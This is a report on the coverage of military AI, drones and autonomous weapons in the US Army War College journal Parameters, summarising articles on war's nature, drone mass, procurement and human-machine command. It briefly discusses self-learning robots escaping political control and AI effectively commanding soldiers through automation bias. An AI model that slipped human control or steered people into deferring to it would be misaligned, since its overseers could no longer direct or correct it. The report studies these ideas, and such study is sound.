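# Military artificial intelligence and autonomy in the US Army War College journal Parameters

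## The journal and the growth of its AI coverage

Parameters is the quarterly journal of the US Army War College in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, where the Army prepares experienced officers and civilian officials for senior posts. Published since 1971, it covers strategy and land power, and since the 2010s its coverage has grown to include artificial intelligence (AI), robotics, drones and autonomous weapons. Reviewers assess each manuscript before the editor accepts it. The US Army War College Press (USAWC Press) publishes the journal for military and civilian decision-makers and for teachers and students at military colleges.

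Parameters is an official Army periodical, but every article in it is unofficial opinion. According to the front matter of USAWC Press' *Parameters Winter 2017* (2017), the full Winter 2017–18 issue, the Secretary of the Army has found the journal necessary to the department's public business, but the views in it are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the Army, the War College or any other government agency. An article that calls for autonomous weapons is therefore not evidence that the Army wants them. However, under the issue's guidelines, contributors who serve in the military or work for the Defense Department, as many of the journal's authors do, may need official clearance before they publish.

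The editors group most articles into small forums, each with a single theme. A section called In Focus precedes the forums and contains special commentaries, which are opening essays outside those themes. A regular column follows the forums. In 2024 it covered civil-military relations; since Winter 2025–26 it has been the Strategic Competition Corner, written by Antulio J. Echevarria II, a former editor of the journal. Book reviews come next, some long enough to count as review essays. Readers can also submit commentaries on articles, and the editors invite the article's author to reply to any they print.

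Parameters authors discuss their articles on the War College's podcasts, Decisive Point and Conversations on Strategy, and the college's Strategic Studies Institute publishes monographs. In 2026 the press also released articles online ahead of the quarterly issue through Parameters Now.

### The policies behind the articles

Authors in the journal often refer to two Pentagon strategies and one directive. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the Third Offset Strategy in 2014 as an effort to keep a military lead through new technology, especially autonomy and human-machine teams. The name refers to two earlier "offsets" that the United States used to make up for the Soviet Union's larger forces: nuclear weapons in the 1950s, then precision-guided weapons and stealth from the 1970s.

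The Defense Department's AI Strategy dates from 2018, but the department released only a summary to the public, in February 2019. In the strategy, the department told the armed forces to adopt AI faster and more widely, and assigned a new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to coordinate the work.

Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, is older than both. The department issued it in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Outside a few exempt categories, senior officials must approve designs before development and again before fielding.

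The directive allows weapons with a human "in the loop", who must approve each action, and weapons with a human "on the loop", who supervises a machine that acts by itself and can intervene. It also allows weapons with less supervision than either, although people often think it requires a human always to be in the loop. With a human in the loop, for example, the crew of a missile-defense battery authorizes every shot. With a human on the loop, the battery fires unless the crew stops it, and if missiles arrive fast enough, the crew may have little power to stop it.

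In 2018 the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Ground Forces Robotics and Autonomous Systems (RAS) and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* briefed legislators on ground robots that could take over "dull, dangerous, and dirty" tasks, and on how the United States might respond if Russia or China fielded lethal autonomous weapons.

### Counting the articles

To measure how the journal's coverage grew, this report counts pieces whose title, abstract or keywords mention AI, robotics, drones or autonomy in machines. The count includes articles, special commentaries, regular columns and indexed review essays, but not ordinary book reviews.

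USAWC Press's annual lists of articles are the best evidence for the early years. They are *Article Index* (2013) for 2012, *Article Index, Vol. 43, 2013* (2013), *Index, Vol. 14, 2014* (2014), *Winter 2015 Index* (2015), and the 2017 list at the back of the Winter 2017–18 issue. The lists give titles but no abstracts, so the fairest way to compare the years is by title.

| Issues | Pieces | Drones in title | AI in title |
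|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 (Spring to Autumn) | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| 2013 (with the combined Winter–Spring 2012–13 issue) | 39 | 4 | 0 |
| 2014 | 44 | 1 | 0 |
| 2015 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Autumn 2018, Spring/Summer 2019, Winter 2019–20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Spring 2026 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Summer 2026 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Autumn 2026 | 9 | 0 | 3 |

In the five indexed years, five of 181 titles qualify, and all five are about drones. In the latest four issues, seven of 34 titles qualify, about a fifth, and six of the seven are about AI. Nothing qualifies in the winter 2010 issue, which consists largely of reprinted essays, or in the summer and autumn 2011 issues.

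Counting by title alone misses relevant articles. F. G. Hoffman's "Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?", from Winter 2017–18, is about intelligent machines, but its title does not mention them. It qualifies only because its abstract, on a US Army War College page, mentions robotics, AI and deep learning. Including it raises the older total to six of 181. Some of the other older articles surely discuss drones or autonomy without mentioning them in their titles. The recent figure does not have this problem, since all seven pieces qualify on their titles.

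Some pieces in Parameters narrowly miss inclusion here. A looser rule would include Brandon T. Euhus's "A Clausewitzian Response to 'Hyperwarfare'" (autumn 2018), whose title refers to combat that AI speeds up beyond the pace of human decisions. In the same issue, Meinhart (2018) reviewed *Strategy, Evolution, and War*, a book subtitled "From Apes to Artificial Intelligence". Audrey Kurth Cronin wrote on technology and strategic surprise in the autumn 2020 issue. The journal touched on AI in these years, well before the subject appeared in its titles.

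The count omits Spring to Autumn 2010, Spring and Winter 2011, all of 2016, three issues of 2018 (Spring, Summer and Winter), Autumn 2019, and everything from Spring 2020 to Autumn 2025. The last gap is the most serious because the rise in AI coverage happened at some point during it. At least one AI article appeared in that period, "Minotaurs, Not Centaurs" by Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke (Spring 2023), on who commands whom in a human-machine team.

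The War College's other output helps to date the change. The Strategic Studies Institute's *Recent Publications* page lists eight entries under its artificial intelligence tag, five of them from February to August 2023: three podcast episodes and two postings of the monograph *Trusting AI*. The tagging is incomplete (it omits the Winter 2025–26 issue, which has two AI pieces), so eight is a minimum. But a burst of activity in 2023, more in podcasts and monographs than in the quarterly, fits the rest of the record. Later entries include a July 2025 study of AI for battlefield maps and planning, and Zachary E. Griffiths's review of Ethan Mollick's *Co-Intelligence*, a guide to working with language models that he recommended to all Army officers.

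The Third Offset strategy had a small but visible effect on the journal's coverage. *Parameters VOL. 46 NO. 4 WINTER 2016-17* (Echevarria, 2016) includes Ionut C. Popescu's article on the Third Offset and American grand strategy, and a year later Damon V. Coletta wrote on how the department should manage the projects under it. Neither title mentions AI or robots. Hagel announced the strategy in 2014, but the 2015 index lists nothing on the subject. The journal's publishing schedule does not explain the delay, because under the 2017 guidelines an author could submit about a season before publication and expect a review in four to six weeks. A quick writer could therefore have been in print by the middle of 2015.

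There is even less evidence that the 2018 AI Strategy prompted coverage. The two 2019 issues in the count came out after the strategy's public summary, and none of their article titles mentions AI. The combined spring and summer issue of Parameters (2019) mainly covered Russian and Chinese defenses, the Arctic and a proposed NATO police command, and the winter issue of Parameters (2019) was almost entirely about military education. Themed issues like these leave little room for other subjects, so the absence of AI titles is weak evidence of indifference. It is better evidence that the strategy didn't immediately lead to a wave of articles.

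Several other events preceded the clear rise in the share in 2025 and 2026. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and both armies filled the front with cheap drones. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same year, which let officers try a language model. The journal also changed editors. The counts cannot separate these possible causes, and because the years from 2020 to 2025 are missing, they cannot put them in order either. A tentative guess is that ChatGPT and the war in Ukraine drove the rise, since several recent articles are about language models or lessons from Ukraine and none has the Third Offset in its title.

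### Where the editors put AI

The headings an editor files a subject under are only a rough guide to what the editor thinks it is about, because editors also have to assemble forums from whatever has passed review.

In early 2013 Echevarria opened the combined Winter–Spring issue with four consecutive articles on drones, on pages 7 to 34. The contents list in Parameters (2013) has no forum headings for the issue, so it is unclear what title the group carried, but the articles effectively formed a drone forum. Alan W. Dowd wrote on risks, W. Andrew Terrill on the benefits and drawbacks of strikes in Yemen, and Greg Kennedy on legitimacy and anti-Americanism, while Hazelton (2013), in *Drones*, asked what the aircraft were good for. The articles debated American counterterrorism with aircraft that human pilots flew remotely. None of their titles refers to autonomy, although the department had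 issued Directive 3000.09 only months before. A year later Ulrike Esther Franke's review essay also treated drones as a question of "US policy".

By Winter 2017–18, Parameters was treating intelligent machines as a problem for theorists. Echevarria placed Hoffman's article in a forum called "Exploring War's Character & Nature", next to an essay by Emile Simpson on whether the ideas of Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, still hold for conflicts with terrorist networks. In this debate, the nature of war means its permanent features, and its character means whatever changes with time and place. Putting AI under that heading made the first question whether it alters war itself. Coletta's article on the Third Offset, the Pentagon's technology program, appeared some 28 pages later in a different forum, "Learning from Military Transformations", beside a study of why the Army learned so little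 from Bosnia and Kosovo. There the program was treated as a management problem, and no heading connected it to the theoretical discussion of intelligent machines.

The Sparrow and Henschke article appeared in Spring 2023 under the heading "Future Force", which presents AI as something the Army will own and have to organize around. The move toward practical matters continued under C. Anthony Pfaff, the present editor in chief. Parameters' *Winter 2025–26* (2025) groups an article on cheap drones and another on AI in command with a paper on the meaning of lethality, under "Considerations for Modern Warfare". The spring issue that followed treated AI as one more item of equipment. Parameters' *From the Editor in Chief* (2026) lists an article on AI-enabled breaching munitions under "Operational Considerations", next to one on how three allies lost their heavy armored forces by copying American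 doctrine.

The Autumn 2026 issue included a forum titled "Artificial Intelligence". In his letter to readers, Parameters' *From the Editor in Chief* (2026), Pfaff listed it first of three forums, ahead of those on the war in Ukraine and defense management. In its two articles, Kevin M. Boyce, John A. Nagl and Kristan J. Wheaton report on MilBench, in which four commercial AI systems took the War College's oral examination, and Branko Ruzic compares ways of buying military AI. Pfaff's commentary on AI and command appears before the forum, under In Focus.

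The new heading covers only two articles, and the previous issue had none on AI, going by the summer letter, also titled *From the Editor in Chief* (2026). The change in subject matter is more significant. All five of the drone pieces from 2013 and 2014 concerned aircraft used to kill people. Of the seven recent pieces, four are about AI that helps people think, plan or command, two are about drones or munitions, and one is about procurement. Much of the journal's coverage has moved from weapons to the work of headquarters, where Directive 3000.09, a rule for weapons, applies much less.

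### Editors, authors and replies

Robert H. Taylor edited the journal at the start of the decade. Echevarria had taken over by the Winter–Spring 2012–13 issue and was still editor in chief in the summer of 2022. Conrad C. Crane was acting editor in chief for Winter 2022–23, and the journal had an acting editor again in November 2024, according to the US Army War College's *News* page. Pfaff was signing the letters as editor in chief by December 2025.

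Pfaff also directs the Strategic Studies Institute and the War College Press. Five years earlier, two people shared these roles. The masthead of USAWC Press' *Vol. 51 No. 2 • Summer 2021* (2021) lists Carol V. Evans as director and Echevarria as editor in chief. Pfaff wrote for the journal well before running it, on the Arctic in 2019 and on military ethics in 2020. He has since become its most regular author on AI and the only person with more than one qualifying piece in the count. His two pieces are a special commentary on generative AI with A. Blair Wilcox in Winter 2025–26 and the one in Autumn 2026. Pfaff has an interest in the subject because he writes on it and also decides how much space it gets. There is no sign that this skewed the selection, and without his two commentaries the recent share is five of 32, still several times the old one.

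In 2020, while editor of Parameters, Echevarria wrote an article for another journal, *Military Strategy Magazine* (volume 7, issue 2), on how AI-assisted analysis might tilt the dialogue between civilian leaders and their military advisers toward the military. He is now professor of strategic competition at the War College, and his columns for Parameters are about rivalry between states.

Other writers appear repeatedly in the journal, though not often on this subject. *The Latest Issue* (2026) lists two articles by Nagl in the Autumn 2026 issue of Parameters, one on MilBench and one on Ukraine, and a review essay. Nagl is a professor of warfighting studies at the college and a member of the journal's editorial board. Hoffman, a researcher at the National Defense University when the 2017 article appeared, had earlier written a commentary on land power and defense planning. Steven Metz, a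 longtime contributing editor, wrote "The Landpower Robot Revolution Is Coming" for Strategic Insights, a separate War College series. Most of these people work or have worked at the military's colleges. The clearest exceptions are Sparrow and Henschke, who are philosophers.

None of the reply exchanges whose subject is known concerns AI or autonomy. In 2011 readers disputed articles on teaching officers the history of Islam and, in the autumn issue of Parameters (2011), on the dismissal of General Stanley McChrystal. An exchange in the spring issue of Parameters (2012) was about religious speech in the military. The Winter 2017–18 issue, which includes Hoffman's article, has an exchange on migration to Europe. The archive list in USAWC Press' *Content Posted in 2021* (2021) adds exchanges on the definition of strategy, oath-taking and the Army in the Pacific. It also has nearly twenty more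 under generic labels such as "Commentary and Reply", and one of those might concern drones or AI.

The editors also stage disputes by commissioning or pairing opposing articles. They did this for nuclear weapons in 2013, and in 2015 for megacities and for security assistance in Africa, where the paired titles included "the case for more" and "the case for less". The issues counted here contain no such pair on AI. The closest thing to a direct confrontation was a June 2023 podcast in which Paul Scharre, who has written two books on military AI, debated Sparrow over whether people or machines would be in charge.

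## Whether new machines change war, and what armies must change to use them

Whether AI changes war depends partly on the distinction between war's permanent nature and its changing character. Military theorists usually define war's nature as organized violence between opposing wills for political ends. Cavalry charges and trench lines are part of its character. By these definitions, a new weapon changes war's character fairly often but its nature rarely or never.

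### Hoffman's case that the essence stays

F. G. Hoffman, a retired Marine officer, applied the distinction to intelligent machines in the Winter 2017–18 issue. He begins by listing military revolutions, which are upheavals in politics and society that nobody can foresee or control. He takes the first five from the historians MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray: the modern state system, the French Revolution, industrialization, the world wars and nuclear weapons. Hoffman counts the Information Age as the sixth. He thinks a seventh is coming, in which learning software and unmanned vehicles combine to produce swarms, self-organizing defenses and weapons that pick their own targets.

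Hoffman uses Clausewitz's "trinity", the three tendencies at work in every real war, to examine how this would affect war itself. They are passion, which Clausewitz linked mainly to the people; chance, which mainly concerns the commander and the army; and reason, which the government supplies by setting policy.

Hoffman expects automated propaganda to inflame or pacify the passions of whole populations. He also expects citizens to care less about wars that robots fight for them, so governments could start small wars more easily and keep them going longer. Once robots can go instead, the public may see sending soldiers as a sign that policy has failed.

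Hoffman expects machines to remove some sources of chance in war and add others. Machines do not tire or panic, so some of the friction that upsets plans in battle would disappear. But broken parts and systems that learn something their makers never intended would add new friction, and a headquarters that trusts a corrupted database could miscalculate badly. Hoffman also thinks software will supplement good commanders' ability to grasp a situation at a glance, which Clausewitz called coup d'oeil, with a "cyber d'oeil".

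He sounds least sure about policy. Attacks at machine speed may force leaders to delegate decisions in advance, and self-learning robots might escape political control. He still concludes that war's essence will survive, because war will remain an instrument of policy and friction will persist as long as people direct wars, write the code and maintain the machines.

Shortly before that conclusion, though, Hoffman writes that autonomy "will change the nature of war in several ways". He relies here on Echevarria, who had argued that the tendencies within war can grow or shrink relative to one another, probably without any of them vanishing. Hoffman's two statements are consistent only if "nature" means the mix of these tendencies in this passage and the definition of war in the conclusion.

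Emile Simpson's article, printed just before Hoffman's, shows that the idea of a fixed nature of war is a weak reading of Clausewitz. In the standard English translation, war adapts its "characteristics" to each case, but the German word is *Natur*, which means that war changes its nature somewhat each time. On Simpson's reading, Clausewitz used war's nature to mean an abstraction, a duel that logic pushes to the extreme of violence, and the trinity sorts the forces that moderate war in practice.

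Hoffman knows the passage and quotes a closer translation of it, but his conclusion still depends on something permanent in war, which he supplies by definition. If war is politically directed violence, then robots fighting without political direction would not count as war, and no battlefield evidence could count against the claim that war's essence does not change. Simpson doubts that a perfect definition of war exists. He accepts that the trinity applies to every war, but he lists robotics, along with law and religion, among the outside influences that can also shape what a war is, and he leaves open whether autonomous weapons call for a new category.

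Hoffman's claims about degree can be tested against evidence. On passion, *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) also predicts that machine wars will be easier to start and harder to finish. It adds that armies will go on killing people because human suffering has the greatest effect on political will. Hoffman also thought land forces might be the least affected, since they fight in such close contact with people, but the war in Ukraine has since cast doubt on that forecast.

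### Davis and the "mass effect"

Colonel Erik A. Davis, an Army special operations officer, argues in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (2025) that cheap drones have changed how armies can use mass, meaning large numbers of troops and vehicles in one place. He does not claim that drones have changed war's nature. An army needs mass to take and hold ground, but where cheap drones watch and strike everywhere, that mass draws fire that destroys it. Davis calls this the "mass effect". Units have to approach scattered, gather quickly to attack, and scatter again before the drones find them.

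Davis uses the Jevons paradox to explain why drones have become so numerous. In the 1860s the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines increased total coal use, because people found so many new uses for engines. Davis sees the same pattern in sensors and computing. A GPS receiver now costs 0.13 percent of what the Army's portable set cost in 1980. He calculates that for the price of one Javelin anti-tank missile, an army could build more than 130 first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a video feed. Even if only one in ten succeeded, that would be 13 hits.

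Some of this is the ordinary rule that people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. The number of drones will keep rising only if demand grows faster than efficiency, so the paradox does not guarantee that there will always be more of them, as Davis implies it does. A cheap, dependable defense against drones would reduce demand.

Davis's other borrowed idea is the Red Queen effect, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run as hard as she can to stay in the same place. In war, each side's improvements cancel the other's, and neither keeps a lead for long. Davis notes that the two armies in Ukraine have often responded to each other's innovations in under 12 weeks. One response to jamming was to guide drones by fiber-optic cable.

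The race has continued since he wrote. Ukraine shoots down 90 to 95 percent of Russia's piston-engined drones but only about 60 percent of the jet-powered ones, according to Ukrainian air force figures in the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 1, 2026* (2026). Russia launched more than 2,800 jet-powered drones in August 2026.

### Lanchester, Hughes and the arithmetic of mass

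Davis's argument about when to gather and when to scatter draws on two mathematical models. Frederick Lanchester devised his during the First World War. His square law, for aimed fire, supposes that each unit destroys enemies at a steady rate, so a side's losses depend on how many opponents are still shooting. Let A and B be the numbers left on each side, and let a and b be the rates at which one unit on each side destroys enemy units. Then:

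dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the fight, so a force's strength rises with the square of its numbers but only in proportion to its quality.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 200 tanks fight 100 tanks of equal quality to the finish. The larger side ends with √(200² − 100²), or about 173 survivors, so it loses about 27 tanks. To force a draw, each tank on the smaller side would have to be four times as effective, because 4 × 100² = 200².

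Davis draws the classic argument for concentrating troops from the square law, and he also traces to it the rule of thumb that an attacker should outnumber a defender three to one. The law doesn't specify that ratio. At three to one, it predicts a draw only if each defender is as effective as nine attackers.

Captain Wayne Hughes, a naval researcher, thought missiles needed a different model. They arrive in bursts, or salvos, the defender can shoot some of them down, and a few hits can finish a ship. In simplified form his equation is:

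ships lost = (missiles on target − missiles intercepted) ÷ hits needed to disable a ship

Suppose, again with invented figures, that four defending ships can each stop three missiles and that two hits disable a ship. One attacker firing eight missiles does no damage. Two attackers fire 16, four get through, and the defenders lose two ships. Three attackers fire 24 and 12 get through, more than enough to disable all four ships before they can fire back, so the smaller fleet wins by shooting first. When salvos can overwhelm defenses this way, concentrating power in a few big ships mostly lets the enemy sink more of it at once. Hughes set out to argue for such ships but ended up favoring dispersion.

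Davis applies Hughes's model where both sides can find and strike each other, an area the researcher Jack Watling calls the zone of contestation, and tells commanders to spread out there. Once a force has suppressed the enemy's sensors and drones, Davis applies Lanchester's model and advises massing for as long as the suppression lasts.

That is a sensible way to plan an assault, but Davis does not fit either model to an actual battle, and drone fighting breaks the assumptions of both. Lanchester's model supposes that:

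- every unit can see and shoot at the enemy all the time;
- quality stays constant;
- nobody gets reinforcements.

In Ukraine, troops hide, a new jammer can change how useful a drone is within weeks, and factories replace losses by the thousand. An attack drone destroys itself when it hits, so the supply of trained pilots may matter more than the number of drones in the air.

Hughes's model suits a one-shot weapon better, but it assumes fire comes in distinct volleys. Davis counts rifles as continuous fire, even though each has to reload, because across an army some are always firing. By the same reasoning, thousands of pilots each flying one drone at a time produce something close to continuous fire.

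Some of his comparisons make drones look better than they are. He calculates that one drone pilot could attack an M1A2 tank six times before the tank came within range to shoot back, but he admits the scenario is "a bit contrived". He compares the price of the Navy's SM-3 interceptor, more than $15 million, with that of Houthi drones, at most $20,000, but the SM-3 is designed to stop ballistic missiles. He also cites a report that FPV drones cause half of Russia's T-90 tank losses, which is stronger evidence because it comes from actual fighting.

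Davis expects armies to keep using artillery, because few drones could even lift a 155mm shell, and to keep using tanks until something better comes along. Drones also need pilots, mechanics and people to update the code, so more drones currently require more people. Hoffman, by contrast, had expected automation to make warfare less centered on humans.

### Coletta's riverboat captains

Davis complains that American procurement is too slow for cheap weapons. Damon V. Coletta made a related complaint eight years earlier, in the same USAWC Press issue as Hoffman. He examined why the Pentagon's leaders could not run the Third Offset the way their predecessors had run the nuclear weapons and stealth programs.

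Coletta argues that those earlier programs worked from the top down because the Pentagon faced a known adversary and knew roughly what it wanted to build. The Third Offset had no single enemy and no fixed list of weapons, and many of the best ideas were in small commercial firms. Senior officials cannot spend much of their time with start-ups, and when they do visit, secrecy rules stop them from describing the problem they want solved. A start-up that sticks with military procurement gradually turns into an ordinary defense contractor.

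As a remedy, Coletta proposes a corps of mid-level officers with unusual freedom to find projects and bring them back. He compares them to nineteenth-century riverboat captains, who carried goods between cultures that barely knew each other. The officers would be craftsmen as well as professionals, relying on judgment that no school or manual can teach.

Coletta's main example is the mine-resistant vehicle that the Pentagon rushed to Iraq to protect troops from roadside bombs. Ashton Carter, the defense secretary who championed the Third Offset, cited it as a model for buying new technology quickly. Coletta thinks Carter drew the wrong lesson, because a small contractor already had a suitable vehicle and senior officials only had to force it through the system. Officials can use pressure from the top to speed up a product the Pentagon knows about, but not to find one that nobody in Washington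 has heard of. In its rush, the Pentagon also skipped standard testing and training, and demand for the vehicles soon fell.

Coletta's diagnosis is stronger than his remedy. He supports his case for the captains with analogies, including Israel's government-backed networks of investors and engineers, but gives no example of such officers succeeding inside the Pentagon. He concedes that loosening control could leave superiors "being led by the nose", and trusts professional ethics to prevent it. The closest thing to a trial was the Pentagon's new innovation office in Silicon Valley, which had begun recruiting reservists for the role, though Coletta doubted that short tours would be enough. Congress was even more wary, and at one point proposed withholding a fifth of the office's authorized money until Carter reported results.

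American adoption since then has been uneven. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the US Military*, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) also published, finds that AI plays a growing role in intelligence and targeting. The Maven system sped up targeting in the Iran war, in which American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. The author, who has experience as an Army aviation officer, expects wider adoption to be harder in physical machines such as autonomous drones.

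### Ruzic and the Lancet

In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Branko Ruzic (2026) argues that scarcity gives America's adversaries an advantage because it pushes them into choices that make them deadlier, while rich Western militaries buy slowly and carefully. He describes three models of procurement.

The Western model, which Ruzic calls "compliance-optimized", puts testing, legal review and accountability first. It usually takes five to ten years to field a weapon and produces small numbers of expensive machines. In Russia's "battlefield-validated" model, manufacturers send weapons to the front early and alter them as crews report back, accepting more failures and very little ethical oversight. China's "systematically extractive" model combines technical depth with speed by channeling commercial AI into the armed forces. The account of China is the least well supported. Ruzic concedes that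 he has to infer it from outside, yet he also credits China with "unlimited defense budgets", which no country has.

Ruzic treats Ukraine's wartime system for adopting technology separately. Donors meet a unit's needs within days, a government program called Brave1 moves commercial technology into combat within weeks, and programmers update software close to the troops who use it. Ruzic thinks other countries can copy parts of this system but not all of it, because only a threat to national survival makes people accept the risks.

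His main evidence is the Lancet, a Russian drone that circles over an area and then dives onto a target. Each costs $30,000 to $35,000, and many of the guns and radars it attacks cost millions. Ruzic cites a hit rate of 77.7 percent. He dates the data to mid-2024, but his source, Army Recognition's *Russia Launches Over 2800 Lancet Drones Targeting Ukrainian Artillery*, relayed a Russian media report of January 12, 2025. The count breaks down as follows.

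| Reported outcome | Lancets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Target destroyed | 738 | 26% |
| Target damaged | 1,444 | 51% |
| Result unconfirmed | 417 | 15% |
| Remainder, presumably misses | 207 | 7% |
| Total | 2,806 | |

www1.ru's *Lancet kamikaze drones successfully hit targets in 77% of cases* (2025) credits the numbers to LostArmour, a website that Shephard Media's *Russia reaches new monthly record for Lancet use in Ukraine* describes as pro-Russian. Trackers of this kind rely heavily on published video, and a drone crew has little reason to publish a miss. Some footage may be pure theater. In United24 Media's *40 Lancets, Zero Impact*, an adviser to Ukraine's defense minister describes a Lancet attack on Kyiv as staged for Russian audiences, though a Ukrainian official has his own reasons to say so.

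Even with these doubts, the argument about cost holds up fairly well. By LostArmour's count, Russia used almost four Lancets for each target destroyed, at a total cost of roughly $114,000 to $133,000. That leaves out the crews and the reconnaissance drones that guide the Lancets, so the true cost is probably higher. It is still cheap if the target was worth several million dollars.

The claim that constraint caused the lethality is much weaker. The Kyiv Independent reported that the manufacturer, ZALA, unveiled the Lancet in 2019, three years before the heaviest sanctions. Ruzic notes that Lancets used smuggled Western parts, including Nvidia computing modules, so Russia gained by evading the constraint. He gives no comparable hit rate for a Western weapon, so readers cannot tell whether a richer army would have done worse. He also describes China as wealthy and quick to adapt, which counts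 against his claim.

Combat experience could explain the Lancet's progress just as well as scarcity could. United24 Media's *Russia Unleashes Next-Gen Lancet Drone With Extended Range and Deadlier Payload* quotes Ukrainian specialists who found a new antenna and an apparently stronger warhead on the 2025 version. These changes fit Ruzic's account of constant revision at the front. He acknowledges that scarcity can also degrade an army. His evidence supports the narrower claim that armies adapt faster when they field weapons early and learn from using them.

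The enemy also adapts, so a weapon's hit rate in one phase of the war is weak evidence of its hit rate in the next. In *Ukraine's FPV Drones Slash Russian Lancet Attacks, Reducing Strikes by 90%*, Kulakova relays a report that Lancet attacks collapsed after Ukrainian pilots began shooting down the reconnaissance drones that find the targets. The Lancet remained in use, and Defense Mirror's *Lancet Loitering Munitions Linked to More Than 4,000 Uses in Ukraine Conflict* gave a higher total in November 2025.

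Ruzic proposes five reforms for the Pentagon:

1. Test AI weapons alongside allies who are at war, with ethics boards that rule within 72 hours.
2. Judge programs by cost per effect, meaning total cost divided by confirmed results in battle.
3. Make fast-track purchasing permanent, with development cycles of no more than 12 months.
4. Set aside 1 to 2 percent of major program budgets for research on problems that combat reveals.
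5. Pay contractors for battlefield results instead of for meeting specifications.

The second and fifth depend on honest counting, which the Lancet figures show is hard. A contractor paid by the hit would want every damaged target to count. Cost per effect can also mislead. Ruzic compares a $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets with a $30,000 munition that destroys one, and finds the munition ten times more cost-effective. This calculation leaves out the Reaper's surveillance and its ability to fly again.

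Speed also carries risks. Lawfare published an argument that military competition already rewards adopting AI before anyone understands it well, and that the harm from these experiments often falls on other people. A 72-hour ethics review would leave little time to identify those people. Ruzic also says the reforms require will rather than new authority from Congress, which is hard to reconcile with Coletta's account of how Congress treated the Silicon Valley office.

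The test-bed proposal is the most persuasive of the five, and the closest to Coletta's. Ruzic would post Pentagon representatives with allied forces to watch weapons in use and report directly to program managers. They would do much of a riverboat captain's job, but in a war zone instead of Silicon Valley. Without their data, the Pentagon would have no battlefield results to measure or pay for.

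## Whether humans will command machines or machines humans

Parameters published an argument for machine command more than a decade before the Third Offset. In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, Adams (2001) argued that faster combat would leave people so little time to decide that armies would have to hand many decisions to computers. According to a press summary that I. M. Esperto reposted on a pilots' forum, Adams expected weapons to become too fast, small and numerous for humans to direct the battle. He wrote that systems already in development would work "increasingly without meaningful human intervention".

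Thomas K. Adams was a retired lieutenant colonel who had served in special operations and military intelligence from Vietnam to Bosnia, according to *About the Contributors*, the author notes in another book. In *The Real Military Revolution* (2000), published a year before his article on human decisions, he wrote that digital technology was transforming the military in ways its planners did not intend. Parameters (2011) reprinted the article on human decisions in its Winter issue, about a year before the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09.

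Speed is a reason for machines to make decisions, but it doesn't explain why people would still have to carry them out. The journal's later debate is mostly about that question.

### Scharre's centaur

Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the directive, gave a more reassuring account in 2016 of what he called "centaur warfighting", after the mythical creature with a human head and torso on a horse's body. Machines are better than people at combining data, reacting quickly and striking precisely, while people cope better with surprises and moral dilemmas. Scharre therefore expected that, in most roles, teams of people and machines under human direction would outperform either people or autonomous weapons working alone.

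One of Scharre's examples is the C-RAM, a Gatling gun that uses radar and a computer to shoot down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. It can find and destroy a target by itself, but Sparrow and Henschke (2023) explain in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* that doctrine requires an operator to authorize each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. Scharre wanted other weapons to follow this model wherever possible. He also noted that similar systems keep the human only on the loop, and that faster combat might make this necessary more often.

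### The case for the minotaur

Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke think many teams will work the other way round. Their minotaur has a bull's head on a man's body: AI makes the decisions and humans do the physical work. The argument has four premises:

1. AI is better at the mental work of war than robots are at the physical work, and will stay so for the foreseeable future.
2. Fighting on land and at sea requires a great deal of physical work.
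3. Soldiers will come to treat a reliable machine's advice as an order.
4. Teams led by AI will beat teams led by humans, so armies will adopt them.

The gap between AI and robots surprised early researchers, who expected chess and calculation to be the hard part. Machines turned out to be good at those and bad at things small children do easily, such as recognizing a chair or picking up a cup. In many workplaces, software has therefore taken over the planning while people still do the physical work.

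Sparrow and Henschke's main civilian example is Amazon's warehouses. Handheld devices show workers what to collect and where to find it. The software stores goods wherever workers can collect them fastest instead of giving each product a fixed place, so the workers could not find anything without it. Long-haul truckers increasingly work this way. Software assigns their routes, monitors their speed and sometimes penalizes them automatically.

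These examples show that people will work under a machine's direction, but it is easier for a machine to direct people in a warehouse than in a war. Amazon designs the building around its software, and nobody inside is trying to feed the software false information, whereas an army would have to use its minotaur against an enemy trying to do exactly that.

Soldiers on land have to cross mud, snow and rubble, move and load heavy weapons, dig defenses and clear buildings. Ships need people to load weapons and service engines, even where a computer could choose the route and rank the targets. Sparrow and Henschke think the success of drones has hidden how hard this physical work is for machines, because an aircraft meets few obstacles and rarely has to handle anything.

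The argument so far shows only that armies will still need people for physical work, and a soldier who loads a gun can also decide where to aim it. The claim that machines will command humans depends on the other two premises, about deference and winning.

### When advice becomes an order

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. Sparrow and Henschke use it to explain how a machine could take command without anyone giving it authority. Their example is the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System, a headset based on Microsoft's HoloLens that shows soldiers tactical information. In a request to industry, the Army listed AI target detection, tactical predictions and a "digital battlefield assistant" among the features it was interested in.

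Suppose the headset marks a figure in a doorway as a threat. The soldier has a second or two to decide and knows the software is combining data from drones and other sensors that the soldier cannot see. If the software has usually been right, ignoring it could endanger the whole squad. Sparrow and Henschke expect that soldiers will eventually feel compelled to follow such advice, and that the army's own rules may later require them to. Under Directive 3000.09, the headset would not count as an autonomous weapon, because the soldier still has to pull the trigger.

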